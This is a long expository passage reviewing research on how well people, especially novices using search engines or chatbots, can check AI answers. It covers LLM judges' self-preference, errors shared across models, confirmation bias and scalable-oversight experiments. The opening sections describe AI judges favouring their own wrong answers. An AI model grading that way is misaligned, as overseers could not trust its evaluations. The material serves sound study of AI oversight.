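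A model tends to judge badly on questions that it can't answer, so it might approve any plausible wrong answer to them, not only its own. To test whether this explains apparent self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how the judge's votes changed. When they reran four earlier studies with this control, it explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

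Some bias remained after the correction. In one test, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers an average of 43.5% of its vote, and 22.9 percentage points of this remained. The medical-image tests by Jin and colleagues, described earlier, also suggest a real bias.

Newer tests give mixed results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers without being told who had written them, and favoured their own by about 1.2 places. The effect was almost the same with or without a list of criteria. But *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign of self-preference when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded with detailed criteria. Neither gave its own answers an advantage of more than 0.003, with average scores around 0.87. That study had only one model from each company, so it can't show that detailed criteria remove the bias in general.

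*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that self-preference depends on the task. Among the answers whose wording was most predictable to each judge, the self-preference ratio (where 1 means no bias) was 1.48 on coding problems but only 1.03 on health questions.

A chatbot may confirm a wrong dose it gave earlier because it is biased towards its own answers or because the question is too hard for it. The rater is misled either way, but the cause affects what the rater should do next. Asking another model removes this bias. It helps with a hard question only if the other model can answer it correctly.

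### A check that compares text instead of asking a model

All the checks so far relied on a language model or something close to one. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with a fixed procedure for matching text. They asked whether the numbers in research papers written by AI agents came from the experiments each paper described. People labelled 211 reported results and traced 158 to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

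A simple search for the number rarely catches this kind of error, and it accepted between 87% and 95% of the untraceable results. A rater who searches a web page for "40 mg" runs the same risk, because the page may give that dose for a different drug.

The researchers' stricter check finds the paper's number in the result files and compares the surrounding words in both places. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered numbers and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them. For one paper, 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the check didn't certify it.

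| | Strict text-matching check | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untraceable results accepted | 7 of 53 (13%) | 19 of 53 (36%) |
| Traceable results accepted | 78 of 158 (49%) | about 95% |

The 49% figure overstates the strict check's performance, because the researchers deliberately labelled extra results that it had certified. Across all the results in the papers, it certified only about a third of the traceable ones.

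The strict check gives stronger evidence when it accepts a result, but the language model gives stronger evidence when it rejects one. Within the labelled sample, acceptance by the strict check multiplies the odds that a result is traceable by about 3.7, and acceptance by the language model multiplies them by 2.6. The language model rejected 64% of untraceable results and only 5% of traceable ones, so its rejection multiplies the odds that a result is untraceable by about 13. Rejection by the strict check multiplies those odds by only 1.7, because it also rejects many traceable results.

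The text-matching procedure and the language model also work well together. Among 129 results that the researchers hadn't used to tune either method, both checks accepted 52, and 51 of these were traceable. The checks weren't fully independent, because the language model received only the file entries that the text-matching procedure had found. The 36% suggests that a second check is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first, but it isn't a rate of shared errors, because the study didn't compare the language model's mistakes with those of the model that wrote each paper.

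### Tempting answers and limited options

Many of these measurements use multiple-choice questions, which can exaggerate shared errors. A chatbot can get a dose wrong in countless ways, but a question with four options has only three wrong answers, so models' wrong answers will often match by chance. Models may also share habits that have nothing to do with the subject. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined the errors of 24 models and found that the strongest pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one very small model.

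Multiple-choice questions can also hide shared failures. When Chen tested models on graduate-level science questions, at least one model chose the right option on almost every question. With four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, every model failed on 12.7% of them. That figure has a weakness too, because a panel of five AI models graded the written answers.

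Random guessing is also too simple a baseline, because some wrong options are more attractive than others. On the Colombian legal questions, models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If one wrong option attracted 80% of all mistakes on a question, two models with nothing else in common would match at least 64% of the time when both were wrong, more than the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. A pair counts as unusually similar only if it matches more often than that.

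This correction helps to explain why models make the same mistakes, but it doesn't make their agreement more reliable. If a wrong dose is plausible enough that both the rated model and the checking model give it, the rater sees two matching answers, whether the models learned the error from the same page or made it independently.

A person may notice mistakes that both models miss. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, but those people answered different questions, so the comparison is rough. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine AI judges, although the people were scored against a majority drawn from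 the same crowd.

Novices may be less help in catching popular misconceptions, which models learn from human writing. A novice who has heard a falsehood before has little reason to question it when two chatbots repeat it. TruthfulQA, one of the datasets used by Gorbett and colleagues, tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. With the adjusted yes-or-no answers, both models in a pair accepted 21.0% of its false claims, compared with 13.3% across all five datasets.

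## Experiments in which people check with a search engine

A web search can lead novices to sources that no AI model wrote, which can help them catch errors that models share. The clearest comparison between specialists and novices with web access comes from GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, PhD-level specialists got 65% of the questions right, while skilled people without that training got 34%, even with web access. Random guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options.

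Raters would usually face a smaller gap than this. The questions, which the paper's title calls "Google-proof", were chosen to be hard to answer by searching. Many of the questions people ask a chatbot, such as what the usual dose of lisinopril is, are much easier to look up.

Answering a question is also a different task from judging someone else's answer. A novice who can't work out what a chemical reaction produces may still notice that a chatbot's explanation contradicts a textbook. But a fluent explanation can persuade a novice who would otherwise have kept looking. GPQA's human scores don't show which happens more often.

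AI models now do far better on these questions than the people did. In October 2026, the best score on the 198 hardest questions was 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls the test "clearly saturated".

Specialists also find it hard to check AI answers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist had proposed the research questions, in an area where they had published. The researchers hid test claims among the rest and had planted an error in four-fifths of the test claims. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, so they must have missed between about a quarter and a half of the planted errors. *DeepFact* had no novice group. A more direct comparison would give the same AI answers to specialists and to novices with a search engine.

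### Judging AI answers with search results

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether search results help ordinary people judge AI answers. They randomly divided 560 American adults into three groups. One group saw only questions and answers, and another also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third group searched for themselves, starting from a query the researchers had already typed in.

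Each person rated nine answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three of the answers were correct, three contained a minor error and three a major one. The average ratings were:

| Answer | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered the ratings of wrong answers whether or not people had found the results themselves. Only people who did their own searching gave correct answers higher ratings. In that group, the average ratings of correct answers and answers with minor errors differed by 0.74 points, compared with 0.32 in the group without search results. This is good evidence that searching can help people rate both right and wrong answers. Even so, people who searched gave answers with minor errors an average of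 3.42, closer to "accurate" than to "inaccurate".

The conditions favoured searching. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, and people didn't have to think of a query. The researchers had also instructed AI models to produce the errors, so web pages were probably less likely to repeat them than to repeat mistakes a model makes by itself.

A much smaller study, Huang and Hong's *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, found a less encouraging pattern. In it, 15 young adults judged 30 of ChatGPT's true-or-false answers about Alzheimer's disease, of which 28 were right and two were wrong. The participants judged each answer first without help and later with ten Google results beside it.

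With the search results, people accepted 77% of the right answers, up from 70%, but they also accepted an average of 1.47 out of two wrong answers, up from 1.00. If "not sure" counts as a rejection, their correct verdicts rose from about 20.6 to 22.2 out of 30, even though they caught fewer errors. In the earlier odds formula, a/b fell from 1.4 to about 1.05, so their acceptance of an answer became almost no evidence that it was right.

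This result is only suggestive because it comes from 15 people and two wrong answers, and the rise in wrong acceptances fell just short of statistical significance. Everyone judged the answers without search results first, so some of the change may have come from seeing the answers a second time. The average time per answer rose from 39 to 82 seconds, which would matter to a rater with a three-minute limit and several claims to check.

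In both studies, the researchers gave people search results or a search box. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people decide whether to search. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. A button opened Google, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

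People who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Whether people checked at all depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots.

People may have searched more when they found a question difficult, so this doesn't prove that searching was useless. Yazan and colleagues also chose questions with confusing search results, and had the chatbot's wrong answer match the most common misleading answer in those results. Someone who searched could therefore find several pages that agreed with the chatbot's mistake. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) similarly found that, on health questions, more extensive checking didn't make people more likely to reach the right answer, particularly on the harder questions.

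### When searching makes false news more believable

The strongest evidence that searching can backfire comes from research on news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular articles, usually within three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict became the reference label.

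In all five experiments, people were more likely to believe a false or misleading article after the researchers had encouraged or required them to search. The table gives the change in the share of people who rated an article as true, in percentage points:

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers compared with other people | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
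| Same articles, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| Searchers had to use Google | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first experiment, the share who believed a false article rose from about 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article as false or misleading switched to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched to "false or misleading".

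Searching also made people more likely to accept true articles, so overall accuracy could have risen or stayed the same even though acceptance became weaker evidence that an article was true. In the first experiment, acceptance of false articles rose by 19% relative to its starting level. Acceptance of true articles rose by 7.2 percentage points, which is a smaller proportional increase unless people had accepted fewer than about 38% of them before searching. Such a low starting level is very unlikely, because across the five experiments people who hadn't searched accepted between 65% and 80% of true articles from mainstream outlets. In the terms used earlier, b grew proportionally more than a, so a/b fell.

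Low-quality search results seem to explain much of the harm. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results that people saw. When they searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. Compared with people who hadn't searched, those who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article, while those who saw only very reliable sites were about as likely to believe it. Aslett and colleagues couldn't assign search results at random, so people who saw poor results may have differed from the others in ways besides the results they saw.

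The wording of a search affected its results. About 9% of queries copied an article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of the copied queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. This was partly because copied queries often returned the original article, but the figures were still 57% and 18% when that article was excluded. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Among queries containing that phrase, which reliable outlets had little reason to use, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the queries containing "famine" without "engineered" did.

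Copied queries can't be the whole explanation. They were so rare that, on these figures, they made up only about a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site.

Like paid raters, the people in these experiments judged claims that others had chosen, and they generally had no special knowledge of the subject. Those in the fifth experiment were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks where AI developers have also collected labels.

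News is probably harder to check than most chatbot answers. Political views can affect what people want to believe, and reliable outlets may not have covered a new false story yet. Publishers of false news also copy each other and use distinctive phrases that lead searchers back to similar sites. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of lisinopril, there is usually no network of sites repeating the error, and an official page gives the right dose. A chatbot's answer about a recent event is more like the news articles in these experiments.

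The reference labels were also uncertain, since the fact-checkers' agreement was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some people may therefore have had good reason to disagree with a label. The experiments ended in 2021, and search results have changed since then. Searching also doesn't always make false claims more believable. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching online, and the average credibility rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

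### What searching demands of a novice

Checking a chatbot's answer with a search engine takes four steps, and specialists have an advantage over novices at each one. The person has to notice which claim needs checking, choose search terms that lead to a good source, recognise that source and apply it to the case in question.

People without training can be confident in wrong answers. *Patients' Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information* asked 189 lay people to diagnose minor ailments from a description. Thirty-four said they recognised the condition and didn't search, but only nine of them were right. A rater could likewise accept a wrong dose without searching because they feel sure it is correct.

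Choosing good search terms can be hard without knowing the subject. A pharmacist who doubts a dose of lisinopril knows to search for the drug's official prescribing information. A novice may just paste in the chatbot's sentence, which favours pages that make the same claim in the same words. Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues started with a suitable query, so their results may overstate how well raters would do alone.

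Many people know some reliable sources. The participants in Huang and Hong's study said they valued sites such as the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. Yet most continued to believe the chatbot's two false statements, about tremor and about recovery from Alzheimer's disease. For less familiar subjects, a novice may not know of a site to trust.

A novice can find an accurate page and still misapply it by overlooking one word in the question. Yazan and colleagues asked which country has the most forest per person, and the chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana. A web page may rank French Guiana above Suriname, but French Guiana is part of France and not a country. The researchers also asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a group of species, and the right answer was a tigress from Champawat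 in India.

In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) asked 5,000 American adults to judge descriptions of patients before and after searching the web. Searching made them slightly better at naming the illness but no better at deciding how urgently the patient needed care. One likely reason is that a web page can describe an illness in general, but the reader has to work out how serious it is for a particular patient. A rater checking a dose of lisinopril has a similar problem, because the prescribing information gives lower starting doses for some patients, such as those with poor kidney function. A rater who finds the usual dose and stops reading could approve an answer that is dangerous for the person who asked.

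### Claims that a search can settle

Searching works best when a reliable page states the answer directly and a novice can match it to the claim. The 155 lay people who searched for a diagnosis could find such pages, because medical sites list the symptoms of common ailments. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 44%, though more than half were still wrong afterwards. After searching, 55 people changed from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, and only four changed from the right diagnosis to a wrong one.

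Searching also works well on false claims that someone has already refuted. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people in China to judge claims from websites that investigate rumours. The participants had four levels of education, from elementary school to a master's programme. Those who used the search engine Baidu were 7 to 13 percentage points more accurate than those who judged alone, depending on their education and the age of the claims. These figures are rough, because only three people at each level used Baidu without an AI model. But the gains contrast with the results of the news experiments, and one plausible reason is that pages refuting these rumours already existed.

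Baidu didn't consistently narrow the differences between education groups. On the older claims, people with an elementary education scored 68.7% with Baidu, still below the 73.0% that master's students scored without it. The gap between the two groups was about 15 points without Baidu and 17 with it. On newer claims, the gap shrank slightly with Baidu, from 11 points to about 10. The result suggests that a search engine can help everyone without making them equally accurate, although general education isn't the same as expertise in a subject.

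A claim that something happened can be hard to disprove. For example, one of Yazan and colleagues' questions was which global investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund focused on India. The right answer was "none", but the chatbot named BlackRock. Searchers could find pages about large investments in India that partly matched the question, but were less likely to find one saying that no firm had made this investment. To reject the answer, they had to notice that every apparent match failed on some detail.

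Omissions are even harder to catch, because the answer contains no false statement to look up. A chatbot could give the correct dose of lisinopril and fail to warn that the drug can harm an unborn child. A pharmacist would notice the missing warning, but a novice who searched for every sentence in the answer would find that each one was true.

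## Experiments in which people check with an AI model

A novice who can't find a page that settles a claim can ask an AI model instead. Early evidence on this was encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers by talking to an unreliable chatbot. The study addressed scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

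Ten people hired through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, each answered 100 questions with help from an Anthropic chatbot and then another 100 without it. Five of them answered multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other five answered questions about 5,000-word stories and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Nobody could search the web.

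| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People did better with the chatbot than either they or the chatbot did alone. They said it helped to ask about specific facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the conversation to see whether the chatbot would contradict itself.

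Each result in the experiment comes from only four people, because the researchers left out the best performer in each group, who had beaten the chatbot without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, an advantage that raters don't have, although their accuracy hardly improved over time. The four people's combined verdict had the highest possible confidence on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those verdicts were right.

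### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, analysed the transcripts of these conversations and suggested that part of the gain may have come from people answering the exam questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. Someone who does this can score higher than either they or the chatbot would alone, without detecting any errors on subjects they don't know.

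In the transcripts, people did worse on exam questions when their conversations with the chatbot were longer. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. When Bowman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger chatbot, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People probably asked more about questions they found hard, so these results don't show that questioning the chatbot did harm. But they give little support to the idea that skilful questioning produced the gain.

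By a rough calculation, the simple strategy could account for all of the gain on the exam questions. Each question had four options, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time. To score 57.2% alone, people would need to know the answers to about 43% of the questions and guess the other 57%. If they had accepted the chatbot's answers to that 57%, and the chatbot had been right as often on those as on the whole set (57.2%), they would have scored 75.6%, close to their actual score of 75.4%.

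The close match is partly luck, because the chatbot was probably less accurate on the questions people didn't know, and people can't always tell what they know. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, below the 77% that people reached. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and the result on these questions. People often asked the chatbot for a quotation and then looked for it in the story, so they were checking its answers against an independent source.

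Novice raters have little to gain from answering the questions they can and accepting the model's answers to the rest. They know few of the answers, so they would accept nearly everything. Better models also make this strategy less useful for other raters, because there are fewer questions that a person can answer and the model can't.

### The score for always agreeing

A rater who accepts every answer scores r, the share of the rated model's answers that are right. With a and b again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers that a rater accepts, a rater who checks scores:

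accuracy = ra + (1 − r)(1 − b)

A rater judges answers correctly more often than the AI answers correctly only if the rater rejects more wrong answers than right ones. If 75 of 100 AI answers are right, a rater who catches ten errors must reject fewer than ten right answers. If 95 are right, even a rater who catches all five errors must reject fewer than five right answers.

Raters who check an AI's answers may catch some of its errors, but they often give no more correct verdicts overall than if they had always agreed with it. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On specialised subjects, the AI is usually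 better than a novice.

### Questioning the model that gave the answer

Recchia and colleagues next tested questioning on subjects few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two options. The researchers gave each person three questions that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had already answered correctly and one that it had answered wrongly.

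Participants estimated how likely each option was, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final estimate. The instructions warned that the model was usually but not always right, and taught them the questioning techniques Bowman and colleagues had described. They could not use the web.

Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting GPT-3.5's original answers. They gave the right answer to 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. The overall score implies that they were right on about 82% of the other 576, so they went wrong on about 103 questions that the model had answered correctly. Here a/b is only about 1.3, so agreement from one of these participants would raise the probability that an answer was right from 75% to about 80%.

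Even the 38% overstates what questioning achieved. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In another 12, the person seems to have succeeded for some other reason, such as already knowing the answer or choosing it by mistake. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's original errors, people noticed contradictions in its replies or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. People who look for contradictions will miss any error that the model repeats consistently, as the tests with paired opposite claims showed.

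Reading arguments for both options before the conversation seemed to help. Half of the participants read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each option. When the model's original answer was wrong, these people were clearly more accurate than the others, and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. A novice may be unable to think of the case against a wrong answer, and the model's arguments supplied it. But overall accuracy didn't differ significantly (73% with the arguments and 69% without them). The researchers also hadn't planned to analyze right and wrong answers separately, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

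### When the rated model guides the research

Participants in the first study had no outside sources and spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people web access and far more time. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. The questions came from the same four fields, and the researchers had written or altered them so that searching for the exact wording wouldn't find the answer.

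For each question, participants made an initial estimate, read an answer by GPT-4 with its reasoning, and estimated again. They then searched the web without using other AI tools and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This is much like a rater asking a chatbot how to verify its answer. In one example, people had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 chose the translation with *klaku* over the one with *krixa*, which it translated as "scream", and suggested looking up the exact meaning of both words.

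The participants who received these research questions got 73% of answers right, and those who didn't got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without reading them, although each participant had done roughly 16 hours of research.

Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance scored slightly but significantly lower (72% against 74%). This difference disappeared among the next 39, whom the researchers paid an extra $15 for each right answer and allowed to stop searching early. Across all 106, people with guidance moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as people without it, but less towards its right ones.

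The research questions were often poor. In *Confirmation Bias*, a shorter version of the same paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report specialists' assessments of the research questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Every set of six included at least one that seemed likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but on average only 39% did, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. If a model gets a legal question wrong because it has overlooked an exception, it may also fail to suggest looking for that exception. A rater who follows its suggestions can then research carefully and still miss the error.

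A few participants had worked in law or medicine, so not everyone was a novice on every question. This experience had no detectable effect on their results, but the researchers tested for an effect across all four subjects, not just the one each person had worked in.

### The same score from people who never saw the answer

Another ten people researched the same 48 questions on the web without seeing any AI output. They averaged 73%, about the same as the groups that had read GPT-4's answers, but their individual scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and another two got 50% and 58%. Recchia and colleagues recruited this group separately and didn't assign people to it at random, so the comparison is rough.

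For a company that wants to find errors, a rater who answers the question before seeing the chatbot's answer may be more useful than an equally accurate one who reads it first. Someone who agrees with GPT-4 after reading its answer may simply be deferring to it, which someone who hasn't seen the answer can't do. If the ten had been right 73% of the time both where GPT-4 was right and where it was wrong, their agreement with it would have raised the probability that its answer was right from 75% to 89%. The real figure is probably lower, because questions that a model gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

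The researchers also trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on 72 of the two best performers' recorded searches, but it did no better than when they asked it the questions directly.

### Why research made people more confident in wrong answers

Participants in both main groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their web research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the people who earned a bonus for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

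The participants' explanations suggest how this happened. Many became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the model. One, who had wrongly concluded that some evidence was admissible in court, wrote: "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another found that the results of the suggested research agreed with GPT-4's answer and took this as confirmation. But a wrong answer can contain many true statements. A chatbot might correctly describe what lisinopril does and how doctors prescribe it, then give the wrong dose. Each true statement a rater confirms makes the answer look more reliable, although none of them supports the dose.

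A rater who searches and finds nothing against an answer can reasonably become a little more confident in it. Suppose a rater starts out 75% sure, and a search turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding no contradiction should raise the rater's confidence to 78%, and finding one should lower it to 43%. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 71%. In the experiment it rose, so people seem to have given too much weight to finding nothing, or to have overlooked contradictions in what they found. Part of the rise may also have come from participants who trusted GPT-4 too little at first because they didn't know exactly how accurate it was.

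People learned something about which answers were right. Between their first and last estimates, they moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. But they still moved towards it when it was wrong.

Raters can't avoid this bias simply by searching for longer, because they usually read the answer they are judging first. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment chose to ask the chatbot for definitions and facts before asking for its answer. One said this had helped to avoid being "primed into believing false answers".

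### What a persuasive explanation does

An earlier experiment measured more exactly how an AI's wrong verdicts affect people. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them false, in one of five groups. One group saw only the claims. Three groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, a ChatGPT explanation with its verdict, or both. The fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations for each claim, one of why it was true and one of why it was false.

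ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. People who read its explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read the passages and 59% for those who saw only the claim. The explanations also saved time, at one minute per claim against two and a half for the passages. On these figures, the chatbot looks like the better tool, even though people would have done slightly better still by always agreeing with it. The results look very different when split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

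| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| (Always agreeing with ChatGPT) | 100% | 0% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanation relied on it too much. When ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only the claim. They accepted 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.3. People who read only the passages reached the same verdict as ChatGPT on 79% of the claims it got right and 46% of those it got wrong, a ratio of about 1.7. So agreement from a person who hadn't seen ChatGPT's verdict was better evidence that it was right than agreement from someone who had read its explanation.

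Reading explanations for both sides made people much better at spotting ChatGPT's errors, as in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, but this time they also rejected more of its correct verdicts. Overall, they did no better than people who read the passages. People given both the passages and the explanation spent as long on each claim as those given only the passages, but were right less often when ChatGPT was wrong. Each condition had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

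ChatGPT had based its explanations on the same ten passages, so the explanation and the passages weren't independent sources. For 18.5% of the claims, the passages lacked some of the evidence needed for a verdict. ChatGPT was 68% accurate on those claims, compared with 80% on the others, and people did worse on them too. The pages that a chatbot cites may also lack evidence that a rater needs.

When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then listed facts that supported the claim. The model was GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023. Current models probably contradict themselves so obviously less often, so people might catch fewer of the errors that remain.

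More accurate models also make it harder for people to do better than they would by always agreeing. If 95% of the verdicts were right and people accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as in this experiment, they would score about 84%, compared with 95% for always agreeing. They would still catch about a third of the errors, but would reject about seven right verdicts for every wrong one. In practice, people would probably come to trust such a model more and reject fewer of its verdicts, whether right or wrong.

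### People who choose to ask another AI

Each of these experiments gave people a single AI model. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues described earlier, in which a chatbot was wrong on three of six questions, people could also consult other AI tools. The browser extension recorded when they opened another chatbot or one of Google's AI summaries.

People who visited more AI sources gave more right answers overall, but people who visited a larger number of ordinary web pages did not. The link with AI sources was clear on questions where the chatbot was right and people needed to accept its answer. On questions where the chatbot was wrong and people needed to reject its answer, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

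Participants chose their own sources, so the AI sources may not have caused the better answers. Yazan and colleagues found that people who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than people who used fewer, perhaps because they were more careful or better at such questions. If the sources themselves helped, people should have done better on the questions where they used more of them than usual, but the researchers found no sign of this. This test isn't decisive, since about 59% of participants never opened an AI source and so provided no evidence of its effect on an individual.

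The questions were also hard for a second AI, because a model that searched the web could find pages that repeated the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, from a better-known 2006 study. Google's AI summary sometimes gave a different wrong answer, magpies, so a rater who saw both would at least have had a reason to doubt them.

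The researchers made the chatbot wrong half the time, so someone who always agreed with it would have scored only 50%. That score is much easier to beat than the 75% or 78% in the other experiments. Even so, whether the chatbot was right mattered far more than any checking. The odds that a person answered correctly were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right, after adjusting for other factors.

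Trust in chatbots raised accuracy when the chatbot was right and lowered it when the chatbot was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to check an answer by sending further messages to the same chatbot, which was the most circular method, and less likely to open another AI tool or an ordinary web page.

People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, which is under-reliance. People who felt familiar with the topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer. Knowing about AI seems to have been more useful. People who said they understood terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" did better when the chatbot was wrong, with no detectable loss when it was right. They didn't check more often than others, so they may have been better at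 judging what they found.

### Friendly and hesitant answers

The tone of an answer can also change how readily people accept it. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave half of their participants a chatbot that wrote in a warm style, with emojis and cheerful remarks. Its first answers had the same content as those of the neutral version. People were more likely to agree with the warm chatbot when it was wrong, although only seven of the 199 mentioned its friendliness when explaining how they decided what to trust.

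A chatbot could instead prompt people to check its answers by expressing doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Yazan and colleagues, studied how expressions of uncertainty in an AI's answers to medical questions affected people's reliance on them. Participants could also use other sources, and those who searched the web agreed less blindly with the AI and were more accurate. But people with access to the AI checked other sources less often than people without it, and they gave fewer right answers overall.

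The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people accept it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Relying on those cues would help raters if models expressed doubt mainly when they were wrong.

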